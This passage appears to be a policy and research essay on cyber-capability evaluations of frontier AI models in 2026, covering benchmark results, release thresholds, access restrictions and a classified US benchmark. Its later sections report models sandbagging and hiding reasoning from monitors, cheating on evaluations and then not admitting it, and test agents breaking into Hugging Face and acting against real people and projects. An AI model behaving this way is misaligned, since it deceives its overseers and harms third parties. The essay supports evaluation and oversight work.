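Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long scenarios in which a model must plan an attack, adapt it and recover when something fails. Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. This supports the broad finding from Zero Energy that Astra is much better than Sol at sustained attacks.

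Irregular's Atomic Challenges are 22 shorter tasks in three areas, and there the improvement is uneven:

| Area | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Evasion is one of the five skills that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023, and performance on it barely changed. Sol had plenty of room to improve in evasion but little in the other two areas. Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. It never failed in the other two areas, so the two challenges it never solved must have been evasion tasks.

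The evasion score comes from too few tasks to support a firm conclusion, since a couple of nearly impossible ones would hold the average down however much a model improved on the rest. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model that is better at breaking in is also better at staying hidden. Neither AISI's ranges nor Irregular's three suites test the 2023 paper's fifth skill, inserting subtle bugs while working as a coding assistant.

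A third source of evidence is *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark from Fudan University. It combines 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications with eight simulated company networks that contain 156 machines. Of these machines, 43 are on an attack route and the rest are decoys. Some of the networks have antivirus software, and some have an AI agent as a defender that reacts to signs of attack, such as repeated failed logins.

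GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, did best of the six systems tested, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. With detailed hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 came second inside the networks with 15.0%, not counting 12 runs in which it refused to continue. The scores are probably low partly because each task had a two-hour limit. GPT-5.5 used about 37 million tokens per network task, well under the 100 million that AISI allows on its ranges.

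The systems spent many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness, which an experienced attacker would have given up on sooner. After taking over a machine, they tended to move on without searching it properly for passwords, and so missed the route to the next one. When antivirus software removed their malicious files, they could often alter the files and get back in. But they repeatedly set off honeypots (fake services meant to expose intruders) and left warnings in the logs, so a person reading those logs might well have caught them.

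### Ranges with active defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of defenders by running an AI attacker on the same simulated networks with and without an AI defender. The defender could fix weaknesses, watch for intruders and respond to them during the attack. Most of the team work for Alias Robotics, a security company.

On two networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the attacker captured every flag when it faced no defender and none against the best defensive setup. In a military intelligence scenario, the number of machines it took over fell from all 16 to none. On a simulated company network, which was harder to protect, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its pace without a defender and reduced the number of machines it took over from 11 of 13 to about 6.

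These are large effects, but they don't show that a defender would have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. The experiments used models from around the time of Opus 4.6, which on average got through half of The Last Ones. The defender could also win by repairing known weaknesses before the attacker reached them, and on the first two networks it finished its first round of repairs within about 15 minutes. Zero Energy had no planted weaknesses to repair, so a defender would have had to rely more on catching the intruder. Real security teams also have to keep a business running, which rules out some of the most effective responses.

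A less capable defender, Alias Robotics' own small model, did much worse than Opus 4.6 on the company network. It detected the attacker ten times faster, but it failed to replace compromised passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that these ranges will stay challenging because better models will improve the defence as well as the attack. This helps prevent saturation but makes scores harder to compare over time. If both sides improve equally, the attacker's score stays the same, even though the attacker is now much more dangerous to a company whose defences have not improved. Evaluators could avoid this by testing each new attacker against a fixed set of older defenders as well as the newest one.

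AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no responders, so it is still unclear how well an Astra-class model copes with a defended network.

### Which stages does AI make cheaper?

A test can also measure how much a model helps an attacker at each stage, even if it can't complete the attack alone. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose this approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They criticise existing cyber evaluations as ad hoc, with no systematic reasoning about the phases of an attack and little guidance on where to aim defences. Their framework covers the whole attack chain and is used to identify the stages where AI reduces the resources an attacker needs.

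A single total, like Zero Energy's median of $168, can't show that because it does not separate the stages. A breakdown by stage would matter to defenders. If AI has made exploits cheap but staying hidden is still difficult, as Irregular's scores may indicate, an organisation may gain more from better monitoring than from another layer of protection at the edge of its network.

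## How do results affect release decisions, and what has gone wrong in testing?

Shevlane and colleagues wanted test results to govern four developer decisions: whether and how to train a model, whether and how to deploy it, what to tell outsiders, and how well to secure it. During 2026, cyber testing influenced all four. It delayed training at OpenAI, led OpenAI and Anthropic to restrict releases, and prompted tighter security. Transparency has the most mixed record, because companies published a good deal about their decisions while the US government published very little about its own.

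### From a score to a decision

A company connects scores to decisions through a threshold, which is a written description of a dangerous level of ability, with precautions that apply once a model reaches it. OpenAI sets its thresholds in a document called the Preparedness Framework. It first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026. The level above is Critical, and a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

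1. It can find zero-days and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
2. Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for a complete attack on hardened targets.

Neither condition contains a number, so no benchmark score can determine whether a model is Critical. OpenAI combined benchmark results with expert assessments, and on 6 August 2026 it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, still in development, was Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, strengthened the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and began monitoring every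 use of Astra as an agent. On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

An accident during testing also slowed training at OpenAI. Agents in one of its evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company responded by pausing some of its frontier training for two weeks. It held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra longer than that, and restarted a large one on 28 August.

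OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical label. The company's framework allows this if safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm far enough, and OpenAI judged that they did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the launch on 3 September and describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to bypass the model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so preventing misuse depends heavily on the filters and account monitoring that back up the model.

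Anthropic had been more restrictive in April, when it gave the whole Mythos Preview model to only about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, under Project Glasswing. By June it had a public version of the successor, Mythos 5, under the name Claude Fable 5. Both companies ended up reserving the strongest cyber abilities for approved users.

Google DeepMind's threshold depends more directly on attackers than OpenAI's does. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the cyber threshold if its help with high-impact attacks adds expected harm on a severe scale. OpenAI's conditions concern what the model can do alone, which is easier to test. A developer using Google DeepMind's wording also has to estimate who would use the model and what they could have done without it.

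### Why a "no" is harder to establish than a "yes"

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a model's successes as lower bounds on its ability. To show that a model has not crossed a threshold, a developer needs an upper bound, and the model's failures are weak evidence for one.

Even with perfect elicitation, a string of failures rules out less than one might expect. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of n failures in a row, to 5% gives the highest success rate p that n straight failures leave reasonably open:

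p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

A model that fails all 20 attempts at a task could still have a success rate as high as about 14%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. An attacker who made 20 attempts with a model that had this success rate would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Testers can lower the limit by running more attempts, if those also fail, but more attempts with a bad scaffold don't show how the model would perform with a better one.

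A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations undetected. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. These findings make low scores from models of this class harder to trust. However, they come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they are not evidence that it has hidden any ability of its own accord.

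One sensible response is to take precautions before the evidence is conclusive, as OpenAI did for more than three weeks in August. Its eventual "yes" was also partly a judgment, because the first condition refers to many hardened systems, while the expert assessments OpenAI has described cover a browser and an operating system. If OpenAI was wrong, its mistake was probably the safer one, since the label required it to add safeguards.

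### Who should make the decision?

OpenAI and Anthropic write their own thresholds, run many of the tests and decide whether their safeguards are good enough, and they have a commercial interest in the answer. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie accept that Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly with Mythos Preview. But they object that a private company was deciding alone which parts of the world's critical infrastructure to defend first. If it overlooks the software that runs a hospital or a power grid, the people harmed will have had no say in that decision.

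Schneier and Lie also doubt that 50 large organisations are the right group to receive early access. Models work best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular browsers and open-source projects, and the vendors of that software got early access. Medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems resemble that data less. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the missing expertise while the field's defenders wait for access. Schneier and Lie therefore want funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, independent audits, and compulsory disclosure of overall performance, including false alarms.

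Wider access carries a risk that the essay hardly discusses, since every additional user might misuse the model or lose control of an account. Audits and disclosure don't add that risk. AISI and Irregular already provide some independent checking, and Irregular's published doubts about hardened targets show that an outside tester can disagree with a developer. But both depend on developers for access to closed models, and that access is sometimes incomplete. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Neither organisation decides who receives a model, so outside testing does much more to address the worry about companies judging themselves than the worry about who gets protected first.

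### How much time does a restriction buy?

Restricting a closed model gives defenders a head start that lasts until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. For models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

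The lower figure comes from narrow tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. The higher one comes from cyber ranges, and AISI considers it weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models, so they may be slightly closer to the frontier than these figures indicate. The models' safeguards barely hindered testing. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI only had to retry them.

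If the same gap applied to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol seem to have broken the earlier trend, so it may well take longer. Developers can find and fix many browser flaws in a few months, but a hospital can take most of a year to replace old equipment.

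### The classified US benchmark

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order, these provisions do not authorise compulsory licensing.

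The agencies had to build their benchmark just as the public ones were becoming too easy. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that agents from the security company Armadin beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

The White House says it finalised the voluntary framework on 1 August, in time for the deadline, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the benchmark was also ready, because the order makes both the benchmarking process and the threshold classified, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes. The order does not classify the framework, but the White House chose to share it only with participating companies, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports.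 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain it on 1 September. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. The administration later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

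There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret: developers cannot train on problems they have never seen, and a realistic test might reveal weaknesses in government systems. Those reasons hardly apply to the rules on which developers should show their models to the government and when.

The arrangement has also been less voluntary in practice than on paper. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. The same month, the government banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, an episode the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic.

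CAISI, the main public source of federal test results, may be publishing less. In June, Senator Budd's office asked the White House about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI and AISI still published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so any such instruction had exceptions.

### Do high scores predict harm?

The Hugging Face break-in is the closest thing to a test of whether cyber benchmarks predict what models can do outside them. It involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and required at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities across OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The day after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Epoch AI argued that nobody should have been surprised by the hacking ability it showed. Epoch cited earlier results on ExploitGym, ExploitBench and FrontierCyber, and AISI's finding that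 both Sol and Mythos 5 could consistently take over a simulated corporate network.

That is decent evidence that the benchmarks measure something real, but it is a retrospective on a single event, and Epoch AI concedes that the details would have been hard to predict. The scores showed that models could do this with their safeguards off, but not how likely a model was to actually do it, which is what an alignment evaluation is meant to estimate.

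The harm a model causes depends on what it can do, who has it, what they want and how well their targets are protected, so high scores do not translate directly into crime. Epoch AI expected the most capable models to have improved security overall by July, because the companies restricted access and defenders were using the models to find and fix flaws.

A controlled trial could measure more directly how much a model adds to what a human attacker can do, but few such trials are public. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports one in which 62 volunteers, half of them experienced in offensive security, attempted one hacking challenge with ordinary internet access and then another with help from Llama 3 405B. Neither the experts nor the novices improved significantly. That model was far weaker than the ones companies now restrict, so the result is weak evidence about how much Astra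 or Mythos would help an attacker.

Such trials are expensive. Suppose 20% of participants would complete an attack without the model and 40% with it. A trial would need about 80 people in each group, each spending hours or days on the task, to have an 80% chance of detecting this doubling at the usual 5% significance level. The model might well be out of date by the time the researchers had recruited the participants and analysed the results. But without these trials, developers that define a threshold by how much a model helps attackers, as Google DeepMind does, have to infer whether a model has reached it largely from what models do alone.

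### Cheating

The 2023 paper warned against trusting test results too much, and cheating is now one of the main reasons for caution. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules. In July 2026 it reported that every model it had checked for cheating sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases. AISI searched the records with another AI model, which may have missed some attempts, so its counts are minimums. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones.

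Suppose a model makes 100 attempts. It cheats in 14 of them and gets the flag each time, and it solves 40 of the other 86 honestly. A program that only checks flags gives it 54%. Counting every cheat as a failure gives 40%, which may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without the shortcut. Leaving out the 14 attempts gives 47%, but that is only fair if the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. It probably doesn't, since it has more reason to look for a shortcut when it is stuck.

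When asked, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before publishing, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its published capability results. This review takes time, which testers may not have when a release is close. Cheating significantly affected the evaluator METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol.

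A model that cheats on a cyber evaluation by breaking into the testing system to find the answer has not demonstrated the ability being tested, but it may have demonstrated a more dangerous one.

### When tests reached real systems

Another hazard in the 2023 paper was that testing could cause harm while it was under way. This happened at three organisations in the summer of 2026:

- At OpenAI, agents taking the ExploitGym test compromised Hugging Face's systems.
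- At AISI, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, the most serious of which was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project.
- At Irregular, an OpenAI model broke into a real website that it appeared to mistake for part of the test.

AISI found no real-world harm from its own incident, though it says only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular had found no impact beyond the website's own data, but its audit was still going on.

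The causes differed. Irregular had meant to isolate its test from the internet, but a configuration error connected it. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access but had not told the agents what they were allowed to do online, and some of its instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. That can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed.

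The unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of AISI's 122 runs: one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and nine of the 43 with Mythos 5, or about 21%. That percentage is not a reliable estimate of Mythos 5's general rate of misbehaviour, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used things it had left in public. The runs were therefore not independent, as most of the statistics that evaluators report assume they are.

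AISI now requires testers to justify internet access, which it used to grant by default. It is adding detailed network controls to its ranges, along with monitoring that can block actions during a test, and it checks more carefully that tasks are solvable as intended. It is also auditing old evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. Irregular paused the affected evaluations and added safeguards. OpenAI isolated its training systems more strictly and began a review of how outside partners test its models, including when to allow internet access and when to stop a test.

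Some of these changes will make scores less informative about real attackers, who have internet access and no supervision. Evaluators will have to decide how much realism is safe, and the answer may change with each generation of models.

Evaluators also based new alignment tests on the incidents. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and recorded whether a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But good behaviour in a test based on one incident does not guarantee good behaviour in a different test. In simulations that AISI reported in late September, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models.
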